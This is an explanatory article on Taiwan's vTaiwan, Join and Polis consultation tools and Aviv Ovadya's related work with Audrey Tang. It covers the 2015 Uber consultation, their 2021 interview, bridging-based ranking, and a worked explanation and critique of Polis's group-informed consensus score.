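# Aviv Ovadya on Taiwan's Digital Democracy: vTaiwan, Polis and Audrey Tang

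## How vTaiwan, Join and Polis work

Aviv Ovadya, founder of the AI & Democracy Foundation, is a technologist who works on the democratic governance of online platforms and AI. Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer and activist who joined the cabinet in 2016 and became Taiwan's best-known advocate of online public consultation. Taiwan takes up a modest share of Ovadya's published work, but it gave him a rare example of a national government that used software to look for agreement between hostile groups and then considered the results when writing rules.

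vTaiwan is a consultation process, begun by volunteer programmers, that combines online opinion-gathering with facilitated meetings to shape law and regulation. For the online part it relies on Polis, open-source software in which participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and which groups people by how they vote. Join is the Taiwanese government's own platform for petitions and consultations, and it sometimes uses Polis too.

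### From the occupation of parliament to vTaiwan

In 2014 the students and activists of the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, which they feared would give Beijing too much leverage over the economy. Tang helped with live streams and facilitation, and recalls that some 20 civil society organisations had agreed on one coherent set of demands by the end, which is rare in an occupation.

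Many of the programmers involved belonged to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a network founded in 2012 out of annoyance with the state's digital services. Kramer's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* reprints parts of *Plurality*, the book Tang wrote with the economist Glen Weyl, which describes g0v's method. Volunteers took data from official gov.tw websites and republished it in a clearer form at g0v.tw. Some copies drew more visitors than the originals, and a few ministers began to adopt them.

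Tang said in an August 2025 interview with the researcher Richard Haddock that after the occupation, President Ma Ying-jeou's approval stood at 9% and cabinet ministers were each looking for a "reverse mentor" from the civic-technology world. Tang came to advise Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio who handled rules for new technology. In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai went to a g0v hackathon and, according to Participedia, asked for volunteers to build a platform where the whole nation could deliberate about policy, which became vTaiwan. Tsai Ing-wen won the presidency in 2016 and brought Tang into the cabinet. Tang served at first without a ministry or a budget, then became the first Minister of Digital Affairs in August 2022.

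### What a Polis participant sees

Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle created Polis after the Occupy Wall Street and Arab Spring protests of 2011. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the software's makers, explains how it works. An organiser writes a short prompt and may add some "seed" statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Each participant sees one statement at a time, in a partly random order, and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who finds a view missing can write a new statement, which others can vote on either immediately or after a moderator approves it. Organisers can also show participants a map that places people who vote alike close together and outlines the opinion groups.

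Polis has no reply button. Someone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a different one, which people then vote on separately. Tang said in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that trolls lose most of their motivation when they cannot answer anybody. Small and colleagues add that without threads it is harder for one person to drag a conversation off topic.

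In the Uber consultation, vTaiwan asked people to begin each statement with "I feel", to write a separate statement for each feeling, and to avoid questions. Its instructions, preserved in *UberX 自用車載客*, also explained that the purpose was to find the range of groups and the opinions those groups shared, not to count heads, so the map could show many like-minded people as a single point. Polis calculates a score, called group-informed consensus, for how far a statement wins agreement in every group. But the voters are the people who chose to take part, so their percentages don't estimate what the Taiwanese public thinks.

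### The Uber consultation, stage by stage

The volunteers divide a consultation into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation (vTaiwan, *Where do we go as a society?*, 2023). People first gather the facts and define the question, then collect opinions through Polis, hold facilitated meetings of the interested parties, and hand the results to officials, who draft a rule. In *Conversation Networks*, Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) consider the meetings as vital as the software, because conversations beforehand produce better and more varied statements, and conversations afterwards turn points of agreement into workable policy.

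Uber arrived in 2013 and soon came into conflict with the taxi trade, since many of its drivers had no professional licence. vTaiwan's existing procedure did not suit the dispute because its legitimacy, as Tang put it, came from having every domestic stakeholder show up and agree in a working group. The organisers therefore began with a wide survey of opinion. To gather facts, they posted a list of reference material that anyone could add to, and a legal research institute compared how other countries regulated Uber.

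The Polis survey ran for four weeks in the summer of 2015, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Facilitators invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people in more places and a better balance of men and women. Accounts of the turnout differ. Shareable gives 3,000 participants, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan*, a German foundation's short guide, gives more than 4,500. Two lower counts deserve more trust because they come from people who analysed the voting data. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 participants, about 100 of whom wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation, and after dropping everyone with fewer than seven votes, they analysed 1,238 people and 98 statements. *Sorting a Public?*, an independent study by Moats and Tseng, counts 1,737 participants,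 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant.

Two groups emerged, one that supported Uber and one about twice as large that opposed it. MIT Technology Review reports that seven statements still won almost universal approval across both groups. They included calls for the government to regulate the trade fairly, for private cars carrying passengers to be registered, and for drivers to be free to work with more than one fleet or platform.

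Both groups also wanted compulsory liability insurance. The cut-off for taking a statement forward, according to Tang, was 80% agreement.

In Small and colleagues' analysis, being for or against Uber was still by far the largest pattern in the votes, accounting for 22% of the variation, against 6.2% for the next largest. These data do not fully support MIT Technology Review's conclusion that consensus had replaced the divide. Responses also depended on wording. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve. Moats and Tseng criticise how Polis grouped the participants. They see one broad spectrum with two poles on the map, which the algorithm cut into two camps. In their view, the statements people wrote, and the order in which they wrote them, suggest more mixed positions and more room for dialogue.

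On the evening of 27 August 2015, officials from three ministries met with Uber's managers and lawyer, the fleet operator Taiwan Taxi, the chairman of a Taipei taxi association, academics and volunteers. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), almost a hundred people were watching online near the start; Tang later put total attendance at 1,875. The facilitator presented six joint recommendations, admitted that some contradicted each other, and gave each side about 15 minutes to respond.

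Both sides could accept "fair regulation" because the phrase left open what was fair. The transport ministry's official argued that Uber was a transport business because it set the prices, dispatched the drivers and handled the payments, and that Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis. Uber's managers then pointed out that 80 to 90% of respondents wanted new rules, and took this as support for a new legal category. When Uber cited respondents' belief that its drivers were not employees, another participant objected that the law, not public opinion, decides who is an employee.

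The meeting produced concessions, which the voting could not. Uber had advertised NT$20 million of accident cover, and a participant asked several times which company had issued the policy. Nobody from Uber had brought the policy, but before the evening was over Uber's side promised to submit it to Jaclyn Tsai's office. Tang describes the other concessions as a chain, in which the taxi fleet offered to launch a new class of taxi to compete with Uber if the ministry would allow flexible pricing, and the ministry said it would.

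Shareable reports that the government agreed on 23 May 2016 to ratify the points of agreement. The main one, as Tang summarised it, was that private cars dispatched through an app should be legal and need not be yellow, while only yellow taxis could pick people up off the street. The group also wanted public support for driver-owned cooperatives in places with few taxis, but did not agree on the form of support. Looser taxi rules were to follow that July, provided the new app-based services did not undercut existing taxis.

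It is hard to establish how much of this came from vTaiwan. At the August meeting, the ministry's official mentioned that a class of high-grade taxis was already under discussion. In January, Taipei Times (2016) reported that the ministry had studied the laws of Malaysia and Singapore and then sent the cabinet a draft with a new category of taxi that could be any colour. The consultation probably did more to make that idea acceptable and attach conditions to it than to supply it.

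The new rules did not end the conflict either. Tang acknowledged that UberX, Uber's service using private cars, had not yet met its promises on tax, registration and insurance. Fortune (2016) reported that in December 2016 parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, targeting Uber. Uber eventually announced that it would work through licensed taxi fleets, its second change of model under government guidance. In September 2019, Taipei Times (2019) was still reporting on extra time for Uber drivers to take the licence exam. Tang later described a settlement in which Uber is a registered taxi fleet that never undercuts the meter, and rural cooperatives can use the same law. This is fairly close to what people had agreed on in 2015, but it took four years and heavy fines to reach.

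### Join, the government's platform

Tang told Haddock that vTaiwan was a pilot outside the government while officials worked out where in the government a general petition platform belonged. That platform became Join, which is run by career civil servants rather than g0v volunteers.

Join has a firmer legal basis than vTaiwan. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can file a proposal, and if 5,000 people support it, the agencies responsible must discuss it and give a reasoned reply, though they can still refuse it. vTaiwan has no such requirement, and Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that the government can decline to discuss an issue there at all. Join is also much larger. In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that it had nearly five million users, out of a population of 23 million, compared with 200,000 for vTaiwan, and that Join's users were older and less technically minded than vTaiwan's.

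vTaiwan has dealt mostly with digital matters, partly by design: its organisers wanted issues whose stakeholders were already online. Join takes petitions on anything, from a hospital in the far south to fishing in a marine park. In one case a group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks for lifting restrictions on menstrual cups, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017. In another, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and other offenders. Opinion split between supporters, opponents and a third camp that thought caning too mild, but the statements that won agreement concerned prevention, and officials went on to consider alcohol locks for cars.

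By June 2022 people had filed 13,853 petitions, and 289 of them, about 2%, had reached the threshold. Bertelsmann Stiftung also finds little in-depth exchange in the petition process. Tang's remedy was a network of "participation officers", civil servants in each ministry whose job is to deal with the public. For three years before the pandemic they held full deliberations on two cases a month, about 70 in all.

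### How much vTaiwan achieved

Tang and Weyl write, in the passages Kramer reprints, that vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak, or 1% of the population. They also write that it deliberated on 28 issues, 80% of which led to legislative action. Both the user count and the 80% rate should be read with caution.

MIT Technology Review described the 200,000 as people who had taken part in a discussion. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, a 2025 profile, gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. The figure probably refers to the mailing list, because the consultations were much smaller. The one on Uber, the most celebrated case, drew fewer than 2,000 people, and one on online alcohol sales drew about 450. If all 28 consultations had matched Uber's, the total would still be under 56,000.

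For the 80% figure, vTaiwan's volunteers use the phrase "decisive government action", which is looser than Tang and Weyl's wording and need not mean a law. A financial-technology act, which permits small experiments outside the normal rules, did pass after a vTaiwan consultation. The alcohol proposals went into a draft bill in April 2016, but the incoming administration withdrew all pending bills, and this one was never reintroduced. PDIS's *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, an official blog post, nevertheless presents the alcohol problem as solved.

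Nearly all of vTaiwan's cases date from its first four years. Its website listed 26 cases in August 2018 and "more than 28" at the end of 2023.

People who helped build vTaiwan criticised its weak link to government. Jason Hsu, an activist turned opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government did not have to heed its results. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, thought the government should have tried it on pension and labour reform, and warned that a consultation officials ignore becomes "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, told MIT Technology Review that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" and had at times come close to ending. Beth Noveck of New York University, who tracked dozens of similar projects, said that most had the same weakness and that Taiwan's was far more institutionalised than the rest.

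Tang explains the pattern differently, arguing in the interview with Haddock that broad consultation adds little unless an issue is urgent or unclear, and that a government with high approval needs it less. On that view, vTaiwan was an experiment that had served its purpose once ministries absorbed its methods. Join's growth supports this up to a point, and Tang says recent petitions there have drawn hundreds of thousands of signatures. But a petition with a guaranteed reply involves less deliberation than the Uber process did, and it doesn't resolve Hsu's complaint, because officials chose when to deliberate and what to do with the answer.

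By 2025 vTaiwan relied entirely on volunteers and had no direct government support. People Powered found that it had five to seven active contributors and about 50 participants at a typical event, most of them aged 20 to 40 and well educated. Since 2024 the group has held "issue meetups", which combine a Polis survey with in-person and online discussion. For the first meetup, members voted to debate whether the central government should make online deliberation like vTaiwan's a formal part of policymaking.

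 vTaiwan's own write-up of the event gives the second half of the question: whether the government should decide when to deliberate, or whether enough signatures on an online petition should settle it.

The group still has some influence. Members thought a new anti-fraud law gave too little weight to human rights, so after a December 2024 meetup on the law they filed a petition on Join, the government platform their work had helped to inspire, and passed the threshold. The National Human Rights Commission also took up some of their feedback in its recommendations on a draft AI law. The coordinator, Peter Cui, told People Powered that the group had no figures on how many policies it had shaped. Three people attended the online meeting of 18 March 2026, according to the notes in vTaiwan's *20260318 小松* (2026). They discussed a new website, further meetups, and plans to work with partner organisations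 on AI governance.

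## Ovadya's 2021 conversation with Tang and their shared circle

vTaiwan's busiest years were over by 24 March 2021, when Ovadya interviewed Tang by video for South Park Commons, a San Francisco community and fund for technologists looking for their next venture. South Park Commons published a transcript that names the speakers. archive.tw, which hosts transcripts of Tang's meetings, has a slightly fuller one that does not.

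Ovadya trained as a computer scientist at MIT and worked as chief technologist of the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Aviv Ovadya*. He told the audience that he wanted to learn both where Tang's tools applied and where they did not.

### Where Polis was in use

Ovadya suggested to Tang that Polis had not become mainstream in Taiwan as Join had. Tang did not dispute this, and said that Polis was one of the tools Join used and was now a permanent part of the government's public infrastructure, but that officials used it only when a case called for it. Only archive.tw includes this exchange, so the remark is attributed to Ovadya based on its place among the host's questions.

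Tang describes using Polis when nobody has yet settled what the argument is about and either no single ministry can decide the case or ministries disagree. Polis then maps the positions before anyone tries to reconcile them.

Ovadya had used Polis to collect questions for the event, but he doubted that this was the right use for it. He thought it worked best for showing how one group's perspective differs from another's, and his audience had no opposing groups. Tang looked at the results and still found some controversy, over a question about being ideological. Ovadya's doubt still seems sound, because group-informed consensus adds little to an ordinary vote count when there are no real groups.

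### Getting officials to agree

Ovadya then asked how Tang had overcome inertia among officials who feared for their reputations or were trying to expand their own power. Tang answered that civil servants favour whatever reduces their risk, saves their time or raises trust between them and the public. A new tool therefore had to improve at least one of the three without worsening the others. A consultation that built trust but took more of officials' time would fail this test, as would a service that became easier for citizens by giving staff more work.

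Almost every ministry that deals with the public lent staff to Tang's office, where they checked proposals against their own ministry's interests. Tang also offered to take the blame for any experiment that failed, while successful ones helped the civil servants' careers.

Ovadya thought this overlooked people who want to own a policy, since a consultation takes ownership away from them however much time it saves. Tang suggested avoiding those people's issues and picking problems that officials have no idea how to solve. Nobody is fighting to own such problems, and even a consultation that produced pure noise would leave officials no worse off. Tang also advised asking participants for a couple of minutes rather than two months.

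This is good advice for getting a tool adopted, but it doesn't cover issues on which a minister or party already has a firm position. Ovadya called it "phase one" and asked about a subject that polarised Taiwanese society. Tang pointed to a Polis conversation about social media and censorship that a media outlet had just started. Without such public infrastructure, Tang said, people would hold the same discussion on Facebook, which was like debating in a nightclub with addictive drinks and private bouncers. Tang's answer explains where people could discuss a divisive issue, but not why a government would act on a result it disliked.

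Ovadya tried again, asking whether Tang had found any incentive for policymakers to use public input besides media pressure. Tang declined to recommend an incentive and said other places should copy the approach, not any particular tool. The approach came from the engineers who write internet standards, who look for rough consensus and then test it in working software. A community could start small, with Polis or another tool, such as quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same option uses more of a voter's credits than the last.

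Ovadya also imagined television showing fewer politicians and more Polis-style maps of opinion. Tang was more interested in making politicians respond to an agenda the public had set than in reducing their airtime. The example was Bowling Green, Kentucky, where Republicans, Democrats and libertarians had learned through a Polis conversation that they all wanted better broadband and more art in science education.

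When Ovadya asked how Tang judged success, Tang said the main measure was whether civil servants trusted citizens more after a consultation. Tang thought it was up to citizens whether to trust the government in return. Tang's other test was whether the process had produced new ideas instead of trade-offs. The trust measure suits someone trying to spread a method through a bureaucracy, since officials who trust the public are more likely to start their own consultations. But a ministry could score well on it and still ignore what people recommended.

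Some of Ovadya's later work resembles Tang's advice about problems nobody wants to take responsibility for. The Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*, his October 2021 proposal for citizens' assemblies on platform policy, argues that chief executives often do not want to be held responsible for divisive decisions. In a talk of the same title to the Metagov seminar on online governance, Ovadya (2022) described working with platforms on pilots for "hot potato issues" such as political advertising. He had been circulating a two-page version of the proposal privately since early autumn 2020, months before he and Tang spoke, so the resemblance does not show that he got the idea from Tang.

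### "Five percent" of the work

Ovadya suggested that working out what to do might be 5% of the problem of governance, and asked what the other 95% was. Tang accepted the figure, saying that reaching rough consensus was "just five percent of work", but it was Ovadya's guess, not an estimate based on Taiwan's experience. Tang's point was that in internet standards the work starts once everyone has agreed on the document. Rough consensus stops people from cancelling out each other's efforts, and civil society groups, local journalists and even primary school teachers can then run their own projects.

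Tang's main example was a set of nine Polis conversations held through Join in 2020 about access to Taiwan's mountains and sea. Many of the restrictions on access dated from martial law, when the government worried that people would go into the mountains to become guerrillas. Lifting them raised questions about insurance, training, conservation and respect for Indigenous peoples who regard a mountain as a spirit. Tang said an interior minister would know little about some of these.

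According to Tang, the conversations led directly to two public websites. One lets hikers register once and forwards their request to every relevant authority. The other publishes data about the sea as the government collects it. Anyone who dislikes the hiking service can build another on the same open interface, which Tang offered as part of the answer about the other 95%.

The example is encouraging, but the evidence for it is Tang's own account, which puts participation only in the "thousands". It was probably also an easier case than Uber, because opening up hiking trails threatens fewer livelihoods than opening up the taxi trade.

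An audience member asked which stages of policymaking Polis suits. Tang said it was great for discovering what people think and some help in defining the problem, but was not suited to making final decisions or planning how to implement them. Those stages needed other tools. Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for public-service ideas, used quadratic voting, and a group chosen by lottery might settle the final details.

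Taiwan had already tried groups chosen by lottery. Tang mentioned one that the health ministry ran on health insurance in 2002 or 2003, and another that the culture ministry ran on the future of the contested Chiang Kai-shek Memorial Hall. Such groups had remained less common than Join mostly because of their cost, and Tang said using Join and Polis cost about 1% as much.

Tang gave no budgets to support that figure, so it is best read as "far cheaper". The comparison also leaves out what the extra money buys, including participants' paid time, expert briefings and trained facilitators. In his Belfer Center paper, Ovadya instead compares assemblies with elections and referendums, which makes assemblies look cheap, and both comparisons can be right.

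Ovadya eagerly took up the subject of sortition. He explained it to the audience, cited Ireland's use of it on abortion, and called it "a very powerful technology". He also mentioned Andrew Konya of Remesh, a commercial tool that, like Polis, has participants evaluate each other's answers. Ovadya had been talking to Konya about developing policies over repeated rounds, which would let a group get into the details.

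Polis became Taiwan's national infrastructure because of its licence, not because it had outperformed its rival, Remesh. Tang's team had tried Remesh alongside Join in 2015 and had no technical complaint about it. The team had successfully pressed for Polis to become free software, which anyone may inspect, modify and run, whereas Remesh "didn't go there". The government could then run Polis entirely on its own machines. Tang had security in mind, and mentioned recent news that the messaging company LINE had outsourced some content screening to teams in China.

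In *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, Ovadya (2023) puts Polis and Remesh in one category and sketches how several such processes might be linked. One group picks the most important problem, three groups propose solutions, a fifth looks for flaws and trade-offs, a sixth combines the best results, and a seventh checks the outcome. A citizens' assembly could replace any of the seven. This sequence is close to Tang's idea of using different tools for different stages, though Ovadya compares it to existing work on using several lottery-chosen bodies and does not credit Tang.

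### The argument over transparency

Another audience member asked what had tested Tang's optimism. Tang described the 2020 online map that showed how many rationed masks each pharmacy had left. Some pharmacies began giving out numbered cards in the morning and recording the sales at lunchtime. Until then, the map still showed masks that were reserved for people with cards, and angry customers accused pharmacists of hiding them. Some pharmacists found that they could disappear from the map by reporting a delivery of minus 1,000 masks. Tang apologised, asked pharmacists what they would do as digital minister, and added an official button that let them take their pharmacies off the map.

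Ovadya appreciated this because most interviews with Tang did not cover what had failed. He then turned to transparency, one of Tang's firmest commitments. Tang had joined the cabinet on condition of publishing a transcript of every meeting, including this one. Ovadya said he had seen a lot of research showing that transparency is harmful in many cases.

Tang replied that transcripts were published by default, but participants had ten days to edit them and could remove anything private or confidential. But Ovadya was worried that people in the room may perform for outsiders instead of negotiating when everything is public. He mentioned the argument that this had happened in the US Congress once lobbyists could follow the whole process.

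Tang conceded the danger but thought some posturing might be good when a binding decision affects people who are absent, such as future generations. Officials who know that those generations will read the transcript may be less willing to sacrifice their interests. Tang endorsed encrypted messaging for candid talk outside binding decisions.

Ovadya was not persuaded. He said that whether transparency works or backfires depends on people's incentives. Tang agreed, explaining that the method assumes participants mean well, or at least mean no harm, and that malicious actors "need to be taken care of". Ovadya replied that malicious actors are sometimes the people in charge.

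Ovadya made the stronger argument in this exchange, because Tang's defence assumed the good intentions that Ovadya had questioned. Tang's practice of letting people edit the record protects their privacy, but it doesn't help a negotiator make concessions in front of supporters. Ovadya's design for platform assemblies, published that October in the Belfer Center paper, instead keeps members' small-group deliberations private, while organisers broadcast the hearings with experts and interested parties.

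### Joint work, citations and acquaintances

During the interview, Ovadya also asked whether Tang had a general framework for thinking about collective intelligence and about alignment between people, corporations and machines. Tang recited a poem that ends with a reminder, in response to talk of the singularity, that "the plurality is here". In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang later used the word for a programme of technology that supports cooperation across social differences. Ovadya knows and works with many people in that programme, but he has few documented links to Tang personally.

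*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) has 27 authors, including Ovadya, Tang, Konya, Christopher Small of Polis and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that worked on OpenAI's grants for public input into AI. The paper grew out of a meeting in New York on 3 April 2024. It uses Ovadya's work to define online collective dialogue and bridging, and Tang and Weyl's book to describe what digital platforms could do for democracy. Taiwan hardly appears in it, and its examples of Polis in use include Kentucky, Austria and Germany. With so many authors, the paper is better evidence of a shared agenda than of a partnership between Ovadya and Tang.

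The chapter *Augmented Deliberation* in Tang's book *Plurality* calls Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, leading technologists of plurality. It presents Polis as a prominent example of what they call "collective response systems" and "bridging systems", and cites Ovadya's 2023 paper and Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023). Ovadya had used Polis as an example when defining his terms, and the book then applied those terms to Taiwan's use of Polis. Weyl and Tang wrote the book with a large group of contributors, and the text does not show whether Tang chose the citation.

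In interviews, Tang uses similar language without mentioning Ovadya. In archive.tw's *Interview with Nikkei Asia* (2025), Tang describes Community Notes, X's system for users to add context to misleading posts, as a "bridging platform" heavily inspired by Polis in Taiwan. Elsewhere Tang speaks of "bridge-making systems" and again traces Community Notes to Polis. These remarks are weak evidence that Tang was drawing on Ovadya, since anyone who works with Polis might talk about bridges.

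In the acknowledgements of his 2023 paper, Ovadya thanks people around Tang, but not Tang, for conversations and feedback. They are Konya, Thorburn, Siddarth, Weyl and Colin Megill, the co-creator of Polis. The abstract mentions Taiwan in half a sentence, as a place that has used Polis for policymaking, and describes the United Nations' use of Remesh in a war-torn country more fully.

Thorburn is another link between Ovadya and Tang. After writing *Bridging Systems* with Ovadya, he joined Tang, Weyl and Siddarth on *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which proposes social media that labels posts with the communities they bring together. Ovadya did not co-author that paper.

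Ovadya and Weyl also belong to the same network at Harvard. The Ash Center lists both among the people in its programme on technology and democracy. Its *GETTING-Plurality* announcement shows that the same programme hosted a research workshop where Weyl presented the plurality book. Ideas probably passed between them, but these ties don't amount to joint work.

Ovadya collaborated much more extensively with Konya. The two wrote a 2022 paper with others on predicting how people would vote on statements they had not seen, and another in 2023 on developing policy through collective dialogues and AI. The second paper discussed refining policies over repeated rounds, which Ovadya had told Tang in 2021 he was talking about with Konya.

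## Polis as a model for ranking that rewards agreement across divides

In his own writing, Ovadya mostly uses Polis as an example of bridging-based ranking, his term for ranking that rewards content people on different sides of a divide respond well to, rather than content that draws the most engagement. He writes mainly about social media in this work and mentions Taiwan only briefly.

### The case against engagement ranking

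In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Ovadya (2022) asks what platforms reward when they choose which posts to show. Large platforms usually rank posts by how likely they are to make a user click, comment or keep watching, because more time on the product means more advertising.

Ovadya is concerned about how this affects the people who make the posts. Attention brings money, power and status, so anyone who wants those has a reason to produce whatever the ranking favours. People pay attention to claims that an enemy threatens their families, whether or not they are true. Sensational and divisive posts therefore get more engagement, the ranking brings them still more attention, and politicians and journalists make more of them.

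Ovadya acknowledges that the evidence for this whole loop is incomplete. Studies have found that moral and emotional language and attacks on opponents increase engagement. But researchers still disagree about how much ranking makes societies more divided, partly because they have little access to platforms' data. The report assumes that the choice of ranking has some effect.

He rejects two popular remedies, chronological feeds and letting users choose their own ranking. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, and WhatsApp, which orders messages by time, seems to have had many of the same problems in Kenya, India and Brazil. Letting users choose their ranking would help them avoid divisive posts but would probably do little to change what politicians and journalists gain from making such posts.

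Ovadya would instead reward posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. Given two articles about immigration, engagement ranking would probably favour the one that leaves readers ranting, while bridging-based ranking would favour the one that helps opposing sides understand each other. The software could look for posts that please users who normally react differently, without having to interpret the text. This matters because software often works poorly in the languages of the regions where ranking does most harm.

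Ovadya thinks platforms might adopt this kind of ranking to improve their reputations, ease pressure from regulators and spend less on moderation. Meta was paying one contractor more than $500 million a year for moderation. He concedes that managers whose pay depends on business metrics may resist any short-term loss of engagement.

### Where Taiwan comes in

Ovadya writes that he knows of no perfect public example of bridging-based ranking, and offers four partial ones. Facebook appeared to be testing a system that moved comments up if diverse readers reacted well to them. Twitter had Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes. Outside social media, he mentions the United Nations' use of Remesh in Libya and the use of Polis around the world, "most notably in Taiwan", to find views that bridge divides. He says nothing else about Taiwan. He doesn't describe vTaiwan or the Uber consultation,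 or argue that using Polis improved Taiwan's laws.

The Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022) makes the same basic argument without mentioning Polis or Taiwan. Ovadya wrote it as a blog post in February and expanded it into the May report. Polis may have influenced him, since he had interviewed Tang the year before and knew about both Polis and Taiwan. But his published argument didn't depend on Taiwan, which he added later as evidence that something similar was already in use.

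*Bridging Systems*, the 2023 paper by Ovadya and Thorburn, discusses Polis at more length. They treat social media feeds, collective response systems such as Polis (where a group writes answers and votes on them) and human facilitation as three ways of allocating attention. Nobody can read every post or hear every speaker, so an algorithm or a facilitator has to choose what people see or hear. All three involve people, items for them to consider, and some record of how each person feels about each item. On a feed these are users, posts and likes, and in Polis they are participants, statements and votes.

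Polis allocates attention first by choosing which statement each participant votes on next, largely to reveal how opinions are structured. It then gives the most prominent places in its results to statements that win agreement across groups, which encourages people to write variations with even broader support. Ovadya and Thorburn mention Taiwan's consultations in passing, but the Polis map they print comes from a New Zealand newspaper's conversation about biodiversity.

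In his 2023 paper on collective response systems, Ovadya states that Polis's group-informed consensus and Community Notes both implement bridging-based ranking. The claim is about how the scores work, so readers can check it against the Polis method.

### How Polis calculates group-informed consensus

According to Small and colleagues, Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people see only some of the statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

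Polis next reduces the table to a flat map using principal component analysis, which finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the middle. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by the square root of a ratio, the total number of statements divided by the number that person voted on.

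Polis then sorts the people on the map into groups with k-means clustering, a method that looks for central points and assigns everyone to the nearest one. It tries two to five groups and picks the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups. Polis adopts a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row, which stops the map from changing with every few votes.

Finally, Polis estimates how likely someone in each group is to agree with each statement:

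(1 + number in the group who agreed) ÷ (2 + number in the group who voted on it)

The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from counting too much. A statement with no votes starts at 50%, and one with two agreements out of two votes gets 75% instead of 100%. Group-informed consensus is the product of the results for all the groups.

Suppose that Polis has found a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and that everyone votes on two statements.

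| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 76 | 2 | 78 | 77/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Statement 2 | 52 | 14 | 66 | 53/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.44 |

Statement 1 wins an ordinary vote, but statement 2 wins on the Polis score because about two thirds of each group accept it. Ovadya is therefore right that the score is a form of bridging-based ranking. It gives the group of 20 as much influence as the group of 80, which protects minorities but also lets a small group keep a statement from ranking highly even when 95% of the larger group supports it.

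Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. In the example above, statement 1 would score 10% and statement 2 would score 65%, so statement 2 still ranks higher. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), by Konya, Thorburn and others, describes this kind of ranking in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

*The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, points out that the two methods can also disagree. Suppose groups of 70 and 30 people vote on two statements, and each statement has 60 supporters. The first has the support of 60% of each group. The second has 30 supporters in each group, which is everyone in the smaller group but only 43% of the larger. Remesh ranks the first statement higher. Polis ranks the second higher, by about 0.43 to 0.36 before smoothing, although most of the larger group does not support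 it.

### Two tests of the Polis method

Blair and colleagues mainly criticize Polis for dividing people once and then judging every statement by that division. They would treat each statement as a possible dividing line. To score a statement, they measure how well it does among both the supporters and the opponents of every other statement, then average the results. One of their measures amounts to counting the pairs of people who both support a statement, with more weight for pairs who disagree about more of the other statements.

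They compared these measures with the Polis score on approval votes from two French presidential elections, with 2,597 voters and 16 candidates in 2002, and 2,836 voters and 12 candidates in 2007. Both new measures ranked the centrist François Bayrou first in the 2007 data, where 47% of voters approved of him. Polis's score ranked him 11th of 12 because of where the clustering happened to divide the voters.

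The researchers then hid some of the votes and checked how far each ranking changed. The new measures stayed fairly stable, but the Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable once more than half the votes were missing. When the researchers also imitated the way Polis selects statements and kept only a few votes, its ranking tended to run opposite to the ranking from the full data. Real conversations are missing many votes. The median conversation in the public Polis datasets they looked at had 15.5% of all possible votes, and Moats and Tseng's figures for the Uber consultation work out at about 14%.

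The test was probably harsher than normal use, because someone who has rated 15% of 12 candidates has rated about two, while participants in the Uber consultation averaged 27 votes each. Even so, the results cast doubt on using Polis's formula to rank a feed, where each user reacts to a far smaller share of what is available. They are weaker evidence against bridging itself, since the new measures also reward approval from people who usually disagree.

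Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 real Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants, which had about 6.5 million votes in total. Polis updates its groups as votes come in, and each update starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on earlier ones. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33, and fewer in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more accurate. But the score multiplies across groups, so a different grouping can change which statements rank highest.

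The clustering also produces at least two groups, even if everyone broadly agrees. This supports the doubt Ovadya raised with Tang about using Polis on a like-minded audience.

Another complication is that, since 2018, Polis has favoured popular statements when choosing the order in which people see them, except between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug removed the preference. If two statements have ten votes each and are otherwise equal, one that everybody agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one that everybody disagreed with. The Uber consultation took place before 2018, so this preference can't explain the agreement there.

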